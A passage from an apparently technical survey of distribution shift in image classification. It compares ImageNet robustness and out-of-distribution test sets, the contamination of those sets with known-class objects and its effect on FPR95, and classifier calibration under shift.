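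This selection also makes classification easier, so the fair comparison is with ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of those photographs and 63.9% of ImageNet-R, so its error rate is 56 percentage points higher on renditions. Its error rate on the full validation set is about 24%, and using that as the baseline would understate the increase as 40 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. The table gives some of their error rates from 2020, all for a ResNet-50:

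| Training | Photographs, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-21k first | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| Photographs repainted in artistic styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

AugMix distorts the training photographs with combinations of simple image operations, and DeepAugment distorts them by passing them through a deliberately damaged neural network. Combining the two methods gives the lowest error on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training has the smallest gap but the highest error of the five on both kinds of image, so the gap has the same weakness as the relative mCE.

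Training on ImageNet-21k, which provided ten times as much data, hardly reduced error on ImageNet-R. Training a larger network on about a billion Instagram images reduced its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has plenty of artwork, so Hendrycks and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ImageNet-R is a shift for that network. The same problem applies to any model trained on web images.

### Do artificial corruptions stand in for real ones?

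To test whether progress on artificial blur carries over to real blur, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, although some researchers had argued that progress on artificial corruptions would not carry over to natural shifts. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment improves accuracy on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which also suggests that progress carries over, since neither method uses the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

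This is good evidence for blur and decent evidence for changes in texture, but it does not extend to every input-space shift. In another experiment, the team trained classifiers to recognise types of shop from Google Street View images of the United States, Mexico and Canada. A ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of new images from those countries and 56.7% of images from France, where the shopfronts look different. Training with AugMix reduced the error on French images only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment increased it. A classifier's score on ImageNet-C is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be when the objects themselves look different.

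### Four more test sets

Researchers have built many other input-shifted sets for ImageNet. Four of the common ones appear below with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

| Test set | Images | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 3.75 million | noise, blur, weather, digital damage | the underlying photographs |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | artistic medium, material, style | the class (200 of them) |
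| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | the particular photographs | source and collection method |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | sketches replace photographs | the list of classes |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | only photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | unedited photographs of known classes (200) |
| ImageNet-ES | 202,000 | lighting and camera settings | the 2,000 pictures in front of the camera |

ImageNetV2 is unusual because its builders tried to avoid any shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process with Flickr photographs from about the same period and the original instructions to annotators. Accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, with a ResNet-152 dropping from 78.3% to 67.0%.

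The order of the models barely changed on ImageNetV2, and the better ones lost slightly less accuracy. If the drop came from years of tuning models to the same 50,000 validation images, newer models should have lost the most. A model's new accuracy is approximately 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that started at 56.5% loses 14.0 points and one that started at 80% loses 11.4. Recht and colleagues conclude that their images are slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images. A later analysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite in the ImageNet-R paper, estimates that only 3.6 points of the drop remain after correcting for a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was put together.

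Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch because they suspected that classifiers depend on superficial cues. Sea turtles are usually photographed at sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can tell them apart without using the shape of the shell. Sketches remove most of the colour and texture, so the classifier has to use shape. AlexNet classified only 12.0% of the sketches correctly, according to baseline figures quoted in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), compared with 56.5% of ordinary validation photographs.

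Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A with the same kind of filter they used for ImageNet-O. They downloaded photographs of known classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, because the original test set was too small to supply hard images for every class. Then they ran them through two ResNet-50 classifiers and deleted any that the classifiers got right and any for which either gave the correct class a probability above 15%. As with ImageNet-O, a ResNet-50 scores very low because of this selection.

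The newest of the four, ImageNet-ES (for environment and sensor), comes from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek and colleagues, 2024). Baek's team used a real camera instead of simulating bad photography with software. They displayed pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, on a monitor and photographed it with the lights on and off. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the test set uses three levels each of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, which make 27 combinations, plus five shots on automatic exposure. The slowest shutter speed lets in 250 times as much light as the fastest, so some of the photographs must be far too bright or far too dark. A follow-up set uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting.

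The other input-shifted sets began as tests of accuracy, but Baek's team tested out-of-distribution detectors on ImageNet-ES from the start. The detectors designed to detect new classes did badly.

### How far the sets lie from ImageNet

Gabetni and colleagues measured the size of several of these shifts in their 2026 paper on detecting input-space shift, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*. They averaged a vision transformer's features over the images in each test set, then computed the cosine distance between this average and the one for ImageNet's validation photographs. The cosine distance is 0 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

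| Test set | Distance at the sixth block | Distance at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.037 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 0.071 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 0.065 | 0.229 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 0.067 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 4 | 0.069 | 0.300 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.074 | 0.383 |

ImageNetV2 is very close to ImageNet at both layers, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C are far from it, so Gabetni and colleagues call the first a near shift and the other two far shifts. They found that GenImage, which contains generated images of ImageNet classes, falls between the two groups, at 0.014 and 0.074.

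Whether ImageNet-R or ImageNet-C is farther away by cosine distance depends on the layer. At the sixth block, even the mildest ImageNet-C corruptions are farther away than ImageNet-R. At the last layer, only severity 5 is, and by straight-line distance ImageNet-R is farther than all five severities. This is probably because the middle of the network still represents fine detail such as grain and blur, while the last layer mostly represents what the object is. Mild noise changes the detail but leaves the object easy to recognise.

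*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. The paper presents a detector that can use different layers of a vision transformer, and treats input-shifted images as ones to reject. ImageNet-R was easiest to separate from ordinary photographs at the final layer, and ImageNet-C at earlier layers.

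The distances are less informative about how much a shift harms accuracy. Gabetni and colleagues write that the distance grows with the severity of the corruption. This is true at the last layer, but at the sixth block, images corrupted at severity 1 are farther from ImageNet than those at severities 2, 3 and 4. ImageNetV2 is very close to ImageNet by this measure, yet the classifiers of 2019 lost more than a tenth of their accuracy on it.

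## Does each test set contain only the shift it claims to test?

A label-shifted test set should contain no objects from the known classes, and ideally its images would resemble ImageNet's in every other way. Most of the standard sets fail at least one of these criteria. Some are contaminated, meaning that known-class objects appear in images a detector is supposed to reject. Others contain images that differ from ImageNet's in appearance as well as in class, so they test both shifts at once.

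### Known objects in the new-class sets

In *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein drew 400 random images from each of eleven test sets and checked them by eye for objects from ImageNet-1k classes. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed such an object, even in the background. They ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

Contamination was worst in Places, where 59.5% of the images showed a known object, and mildest in the iNaturalist plants, at 2.5%. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with ImageNet. Places includes "hayfield", although hay is an ImageNet class, and its "underwater" category mostly shows coral reefs and scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. In other cases the category is suitable, but individual photographs also contain a known object. An aeroplane crosses a picture of the sky, a plate lies next to a table knife, and the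 stripes in the Textures category "striped" often belong to a zebra. Reading the list of categories more carefully would have caught "hayfield" but not these individual photographs. One research team had already removed four categories from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", and 20% of the remaining images were contaminated, compared with 25.6% of the full set.

The 20.2% in ImageNet-O is more surprising, because the graduate students who picked its images had memorised the class list. Overlapping names in ImageNet-21k, such as "pickle" and "cucumber", are part of the problem. The filter probably made this worse, because a ResNet-50 should be confident about a cucumber filed under "pickle".

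The audit did not include SUN, but most of SUN's categories are also in Places. *COSTARR* (2025), which proposes a new detector, examined Places photographs that its detector accepted and a rival detector rejected. Many matched ImageNet training photographs of the predicted class, which partly confirms the audit. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found the same fault in test sets for object detectors, which locate things in an image as well as naming them.

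### What contamination does to FPR95

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 images in a "new-class" test set show known objects. A perfect detector rejects the other 800 and should accept these 200. The FPR95 threshold rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of ImageNet's own photographs, so if the detector scores the 200 images similarly, it accepts about 190 of them. Its measured FPR95 is then 19%, even though it accepted no images of new classes.

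A worse detector can get a better (lower) FPR95. Suppose a second detector wrongly accepts 80 of the 800 new-class images, but misses most of the known objects and so accepts only 60 of the 200 images that contain them. Its FPR95 is 14% (140 of 1,000).

Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counted its confidence as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that MSP rejected the image, and the evaluation counted this as a success.

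Removing the contaminated images from the Places sample lowered the vision transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis detector. On Species, a set of iNaturalist photographs, the drops were 25.6 and 33.2 points. Contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and made the difference between them look smaller.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer and the most accurate of the eight ImageNet classifiers they tested. The table compares the lowest FPR95 they found on each test set with that of a perfect detector, which is 95% of the contaminated share. 360OpenSet, ImageNet-1k-OOD and COOD, which have not been described so far, all come from parts of ImageNet outside the 1,000 classes.

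| Test set | Images with a known object | Perfect detector's FPR95 | Best FPR95 on EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 30.5% | 48.2% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 36.3% | 13.8% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% |
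| SSB-Easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% |

On nine of the eleven sets, the best real detector gets a lower FPR95 than the perfect detector. Some of these differences could be sampling error, since a share estimated from 400 images may be off by about five points, but the difference on Places is much too large for that. The real detector accepted 25.3% of the Places images, and 59.5% of them contain a known object. Even if it rejected every clean image, it must also have rejected more than half of the images with a known object.

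There are several likely reasons. Many of the objects are small or in the background, and training a classifier to give one label per image does little to make it respond to them. A wide view of a hayfield may also look unlike ImageNet's photographs of hay, in which case the detector is reacting to an input shift. Picking the best of 21 detectors for each set also favours the detector that rejects the largest number of contaminated images. Whatever the mix of reasons, a very low FPR95 on Places is not clearly a good result.

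Some researchers now avoid contaminated test sets or use them as a warning. *COSTARR* leaves any set with more than 20% contamination out of its main results. *ClusterMine* (2025) deliberately keeps Places as a "bad benchmark". Of the six detectors it compares, MCM has the highest AUROC on Places and the lowest on NINCOv2, a hand-picked set with almost no known objects. However, the six are within about 2 points of each other on Places, which weakens the evidence from this reversal.

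### Wrong labels among the known classes

Some of ImageNet's own photographs have the opposite problem and show no known class. A project called ReImageNet recently relabelled all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these using reverse image search and a language model's description, and added a third when the two disagreed. They concluded that 655 images definitely show something outside the known classes, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 contained a known class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

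The 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set and should not affect FPR95 much, since its threshold is already set so that a detector can reject 5% of the known images. But ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of every validation image, including these, so about 49,000 of its images have no correct label among the 1,000 classes.

Label errors matter much more in test sets made by filtering. Suppose 60 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, roughly the rate an earlier study estimated for the validation set. A good classifier will appear to fail on nearly all of those 60. If it also fails on a fifth of the other 940, a filter that keeps only its failures will keep about 248 photographs, almost a quarter of them with wrong labels.

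*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines two sets built from such failures, ImageNet-A and the more recent ImageNet-Hard. It estimates that 36% of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for its own judges' mistakes, though the corrected figure is uncertain and ranges from 36% to 59%. Some of these images show a different known class and others show no known class, so a test set meant to contain only known classes can also contain label-shifted images.

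### New classes that also look different

Removing every known object from Places would still leave a set of landscapes, which differ from ImageNet's photographs in framing, source and fine detail as well as in class. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort images by visual similarity and similarity of meaning, which makes the difficulty easy to see:

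| | Looks like the training images | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar meaning** | ordinary test image | "shifted" |
| **Different meaning** | "near" | "far" |

A test of ImageNet photographs against cleaned-up landscapes uses only the top left and bottom right of this table, so the two sets differ in both class and appearance. A detector that responds to new classes can then get the same score as one that responds to unusual pictures. To tell the two detectors apart, researchers need new-class images that look like ImageNet's, or known-class images that don't.

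Textures has an extreme form of this problem because many of its pictures show no whole object. The iNaturalist plants are nearly free of contamination, but they cover one narrow subject from one website. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky criticise iNaturalist, SUN and Textures for this lack of variety. A detector could do well on iNaturalist and SUN by learning little more than what a nature photograph looks like.

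### Four replacements

Researchers have built several sets to fix one or both faults.

| Test set | Size | Source | How the builders kept out known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 images | Open Images | people judged individual images |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark | two sets of 1,000 classes | ImageNet-21k | distance in WordNet |
| NINCO | 5,879 images, 64 classes | mixed | the authors inspected every image |
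| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 images, 637 classes | ImageNet-21k | rules for classes, then partial inspection |

The team that developed the ViM detector built OpenImage-O from Open Images, a large general collection, by having human labellers mark the pictures that showed no ImageNet class. Its contamination is low, at 4.9%, and its subjects vary widely. But the pictures come from a different source and collection process than ImageNet's, so a detector might still respond to their appearance.

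The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) draws both of its halves, SSB-Hard and SSB-Easy, from ImageNet-21k, which keeps the style of the photographs close to ImageNet-1k's. Its builders chose classes by their distance from the known ones in the WordNet hierarchy and put the closer ones in SSB-Hard. According to *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the benchmark is meant to test only semantic shift. SSB controls style well, but it is contaminated with known classes. For example, it includes "rainbow lorikeet" although "lorikeet" is a known class. SSB-Easy is the more contaminated half, even though its classes are supposedly farther from the known ones. Because of the contamination, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% on SSB-Hard, so SCALE's 68.3% is not as bad as it looks.

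Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult set without looking at the images, so they inspected the images for NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") themselves. They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications, and rejected it if it fitted any of the names for an ImageNet class, even loosely. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because one name for the ImageNet class is simply "orangutan", although another is the Latin name for the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion. They then looked at every photograph, with a vision transformer's top five predictions displayed beside it as a reminder of the class list. They removed any image that contained even part of an object from an ImageNet class, any doubtful case, and any image that didn't show the new class, such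 as a photograph of animal tracks.

NINCO is therefore about as free of contamination as hand inspection can make it, but its images come from several sources. Thirty-five of the 64 classes come from Species, seven from a food collection, and one from ImageNet-21k. The classes were also chosen to be varied and difficult, so a detector's average score over them does not estimate its performance on new classes in general. The differences between classes are more informative. With the Mahalanobis detector, a vision transformer accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, usually as bagels.

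The paper adds 17 sets of simple artificial images, and a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of its images. The sets include plain black, white and grey images, because a broken camera may produce them. ViM on a ConvNeXt classifier accepted all of these plain images, so images that look very different from ImageNet are not always easy to reject.

### How ImageNet-OOD excludes doubtful classes

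ImageNet-OOD is the most careful attempt to control both faults. Yang and colleagues also took its images from ImageNet-21k, and then removed classes by these rules:

1. Remove every ImageNet-1k class and everything above or below it in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" goes because it includes the known class "ice cream".
2. Remove everything under "organism". WordNet mixes scientific and everyday categories of living things, so "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle without being listed as a broader term for them.
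3. Remove classes that the classifier may in effect have learned already, like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles.
4. Remove classes that people confuse by eye. This covers violas, which look like violins, and aqualungs, which nearly always appear on the back of a scuba diver.

The fourth rule needed human judgement. The first two rules left 5,074 classes, and comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues compared each candidate only with known classes that shared its immediate parent in WordNet. An oven, for example, shares the parent "kitchen appliance" with the known class "microwave". This left 13,831 pairs, from which they selected 1,000 classes. Later checks reduced these to 637.

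The shortcut assumes that classes far apart in WordNet don't look alike, but the aqualung and the diver are a counterexample. To catch such cases, Yang and colleagues examined the 1,000 images whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet's validation photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues write that the builders inspected every image, but the appendix of the ImageNet-OOD paper describes only these partial checks.

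Some ImageNet-OOD images probably still contain known objects. The class list includes dozens of cooked dishes, such as paella and moussaka, and the 2023 audit counted a plate beside a table knife as a known object. The second rule also has gaps, since the list still contains nurses, astronauts and referees. ImageNet-OOD is therefore better than NINCO at controlling appearance but probably worse at excluding known objects. The two are about equally hard for EVA02-L, whose best FPR95 is 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO.

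The 655 mislabelled validation images, which Rozumnyi and colleagues propose as a separate test set, control appearance even better because they went through ImageNet-1k's own collection process. They are also much harder, with a best FPR95 of 65.0% on EVA02-L. Similar appearance explains only part of this difficulty. People had already mistaken every image for a known class, and 358 of the images show a close relative of their labelled class. ImageNet's training images went through the same process and presumably contain similar mistakes, so the classifier may have learned to label Denison barbs as electric rays.

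### Near and far

Papers often divide label-shifted sets into near and far. Mukhoti and colleagues defined these terms by appearance and meaning because other researchers were using them to describe how hard a set is to detect and had no model-independent measure of nearness.

For ImageNet, OpenOOD still divides test sets into near and far by how difficult they are for detectors. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide the sets by meaning. The near sets are SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Detectors therefore do worse on the near sets by definition, because OpenOOD classed those sets as near for being harder.

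Difficulty also depends on the classifier and on contamination. On EVA02-L, the best detector has a higher FPR95 on the far set Textures than on the near set NINCO. Textures may look harder here only because a quarter of its images show known objects. Part of SSB-Hard's difficulty, and so part of its nearness, also comes from the 41.6% of its images that a good detector should accept.

### Is there a sharp line between the shifts?

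Contamination is a practical problem that enough inspection can fix. Deciding whether a cat is new to a classifier of dogs and vehicles is a more fundamental problem, because looking at the picture can't settle it.

ImageNet-OOD leaves such cases out. For every pair of known classes, Yang and colleagues found the WordNet category that contains both, then widened each class until it sat just below such a category. If the known classes were only dogs and vehicles, "dog" would widen to something like "animal", and a cat would no longer count as new. This is a reasonable way to get a clean test, but it uses WordNet to guess what the classifier learned, without examining the classifier. It also removes cases where a deployed system is likely to need help, since a user with a dog classifier may well point it at a cat.

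In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should measure how far an image has shifted rather than debate whether it is out-of-distribution. They compare that debate to the Sorites paradox, in which someone takes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and nobody can say when it stops being a heap. So they graded about 11.6 million ImageNet-21k images on two scales, one for meaning and one for appearance.

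Both scales rely on CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image or a caption into a list of numbers, and a matching image and caption get similar lists. Long and colleagues multiply this list by a matrix so that the first half of the result should represent meaning and the second half appearance. They learn the matrix from captions alone, because captions are easy to edit. The resulting lists for "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog" should agree in the first half, while those for "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" should agree in the second.

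The distance in meaning between a test image *x* and ImageNet-1k is

D(x) = min over *z* of dist(x₁, z₁)

where *z* runs over the ImageNet-1k images, x₁ and z₁ are the first halves, and dist is the cosine distance. The distance in appearance is the same with the second halves. (In practice, they use the tenth-nearest image instead of the nearest, to reduce noise.) They split each distance into eight levels, which gives a grid of 64 cells, and tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50.

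For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest shift in meaning to the largest. MSP gained about 5.6 points per level. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only about 1.3 and 0.8, so they seem to respond to something other than the shift in meaning. Changes in appearance had a smaller effect and usually lowered AUROC, with MSP losing about 2 points per level.

ImageNet-21k contains few extreme styles, so Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass. Several detectors did better on these images as the appearance shifted further. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes it harder to recognize what an image shows, while an extreme change is enough by itself to make a detector reject the image.

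The grid includes intermediate cases that other test sets have to exclude, but its two scales, shift in meaning and shift in appearance, are not independent. The cell with the smallest shift in both has 472,201 images, while the cell with the smallest shift in meaning and the largest in appearance has none. Of the images with the largest shift in appearance, 88% also have the largest shift in meaning. Averages over successive rows of the grid therefore cover different mixes of images. The generated images avoid this, with 5,000 in each cell, but a detector may recognise that they are generated.

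A more serious weakness is that a model, CLIP, measures both distances. Long and colleagues call it a "referee" and assume that its enormous training set covered all the images in the benchmark. Their own checks show that CLIP separates meaning from appearance only roughly. Using just the half that should represent appearance, it still identifies the right ImageNet class 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. Using just the half for meaning, it gets 67.5% right on ordinary photographs but only 43.1% on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C adds noise and blur to photographs without changing the objects in them, so this damage must have moved the images on the scale that is supposed to ignore appearance.

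## What risk does each kind of shift expose?

Any label a classifier gives a label-shifted image is wrong, so the only safe output is no answer. The risk is that the classifier confidently gives a label anyway. On input-shifted images, its error rate lies between its ordinary rate and 100%. The risks are that the classifier loses accuracy, that its confidence doesn't fall to match, and that a cautious system rejects images the classifier would have labeled correctly.

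### Ten thousand images

Suppose a classifier receives the following 10,000 images. The numbers are invented.

| Images | Number | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of known classes | 7,800 | 80% | 6,240 | 1,560 |
| Corrupted photographs of known classes | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New classes | 200 | 0% | 0 | 200 |

Rejecting all the new-class images removes 200 errors without discarding any correct answers. Rejecting all the corrupted images removes 1,000 errors but also discards 1,000 correct answers. The classifier would have got 400 of these 2,000 images wrong at its ordinary accuracy, so corruption did not cause all 1,000 errors. Ordinary photographs produce the most errors, and neither policy removes any of those.

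Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose that a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as withholding a right one, and that the classifier's accuracy on some group of images is *a*. Rejecting the group avoids an average harm of c(1 − a) per image and costs *a* per image, so it pays when

c > a / (1 − a)

For new classes, the accuracy *a* is 0, so refusing every image is better than answering every image if wrong answers do any harm. For the corrupted images, refusing everything is better only if a wrong answer is worse than a withheld right one. For the ordinary photographs, it is better only if a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as a withheld right one. In that case, the classifier is useful only if some method can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

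The balance changes quickly with the mix of images:

| Change to the 10,000 images | Wrong on corrupted | Right on corrupted | Wrong on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Milder corruption (75% accuracy) | 500 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Severe corruption (10% accuracy) | 1,800 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 corrupted and 2,000 new-class images | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |

When corruption is milder, rejecting the corrupted images discards three correct answers for every error it removes, so the main risk is rejecting images that the classifier would have gotten right. When corruption is severe, rejecting them removes nine errors for every correct answer lost. The last row might describe a phone app that people point at anything, where new classes cause twenty times as many errors as corruption. In general, new classes cause more errors than corruption when images from new classes outnumber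 the corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong.

Real detectors make mistakes, so a detector that rejects new-class images also rejects some images of known classes. Suppose a detector's threshold accepts 95% of the ordinary photographs and half of the new-class images. It then rejects 100 of the 200 new-class images and 390 of the 7,800 ordinary photographs. Most of the images it rejects belong to known classes because new classes are rare in this stream.

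### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A loss of accuracy is less dangerous if the classifier's confidence falls by the same amount, because users can then see that its answers have become less reliable. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the N images:

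ECE = Σ (|Bₛ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₛ) − confidence(Bₛ)|

On label-shifted images, the accuracy is zero in every bin, so the ECE equals the average confidence. The CIFAR-10 network that gave scene photographs an average MSP of 72% therefore had an ECE of 72 percentage points on them.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration under shift. The study tested ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet photographs with 16 types of corruption at five severities, for a total of 80 corrupted versions of the test set. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over those versions, in percentage points.

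| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout at test time | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant tuned on ordinary validation images. Dropout at test time switches off random parts of the network and averages over many runs, and an ensemble averages separately trained networks. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling calibrated the network well on ordinary and slightly corrupted images, but not on heavily corrupted ones.

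Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits on new classes, using images of letters from a set called Not-MNIST. With most of the methods, the networks gave confident answers. The test was small and used simple images, and the methods ranked differently on digits than on photographs, so it is weak evidence about which method to use on ImageNet.

Calibration on artificially corrupted images may also be a poor predictor of calibration in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides with a different stain. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated under shift than classifiers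 trained from scratch. Ensembling again improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned models were the best calibrated overall.

Surprisingly, label-shifted images can improve calibration on input-shifted ones. Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures from Textures to the images they used for calibration, about one for every ten ordinary images. This reduced the calibration error of single models under shift, even on medical images that look nothing like Textures, but it often made calibration worse on ordinary images. Temperature scaling can have this effect because it adjusts only one constant. If the textures push that constant towards lower confidence, confidence falls on every image, including those where it was already about right. For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse under shift too.

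Four of the eight tasks also change how common the classes are, which statisticians call label shift. So some of the calibration error in those tasks could come from the change in class frequencies rather than the change in how the images look.

Classifiers' confidence may also drop less on unfamiliar things than on damaged pictures. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort images into 25 broad categories such as "dog" and "fungus". They trained on 383 ImageNet-1k classes and tested on 3,872 other ImageNet classes from the same categories. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the familiar subtypes to 60.7% on the unseen ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

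They then corrupted images of the familiar subtypes until the network lost the same amount of accuracy. Corruption lowered confidence by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 for unseen subtypes. The averages over four datasets were 17.3 and 9.9 points. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on unseen subtypes, and temperature scaling could not eliminate the gap in calibration.

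An unseen breed of dog is still a dog, so these subtypes are not label-shifted. The networks had also started from random weights. When Su and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet-1k instead, confidence fell more on the unseen subtypes, and the ratio of this drop to the drop in accuracy was close to the ratio under corruption. The original result is therefore a warning about classifiers trained from scratch on a few broad categories, and may not apply to those that start from richer features.

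### A sofa, a rare insect and an ageing camera

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, tested detectors separately on three problems that a deployed classifier might face:

- **Irrelevant inputs:** someone photographs a sofa with an app for recognising dog breeds.
- **New classes:** a system for identifying insects receives a rare species that its developers would like to add.
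- **Domain shift:** a surveillance camera ages and its pictures deteriorate, although they still show known classes.

The sofa and the insect are both label-shifted, but the insect looks much more like the training images. To test irrelevant inputs, Techapanurak and Okatani trained classifiers for dogs, seedlings, food, birds and cars, and showed each one the images from the other four tasks. When the classifiers started from a network trained on ImageNet, every detector had AUROCs close to the maximum on this test. To test new classes, they held out five dog breeds from a classifier of 20, and 47 dishes from a classifier of 46 others.

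Domain shift required a different test, because the aim was to detect whether the classifier's accuracy had fallen. A detector's scores were averaged over a batch of images, and a small network was trained to convert the average into an estimated error rate. A system could then raise an alarm if the estimate was too high. This estimator was trained on six types of corruption and tested on 13 others. The table gives results for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

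| Detector | New dog breeds, AUROC | New dishes, AUROC | Corrupted food, error of estimate | Corrupted ImageNet, error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.7% | 84.6% | 6.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Cosine | 94.1% | 85.7% | 6.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7% | 61.9% | 15.6 points | 15.1 points |

The cosine detector replaces the network's last layer and measures the angle between an image's features and the direction for each class. It did well on all three problems, while the Mahalanobis detector did well only on irrelevant inputs. Techapanurak and Okatani explain that the Mahalanobis detector reacts to unusual images even when the classifier gets them right. It therefore estimates accuracy poorly, and a system that used it to refuse images would discard correct answers.

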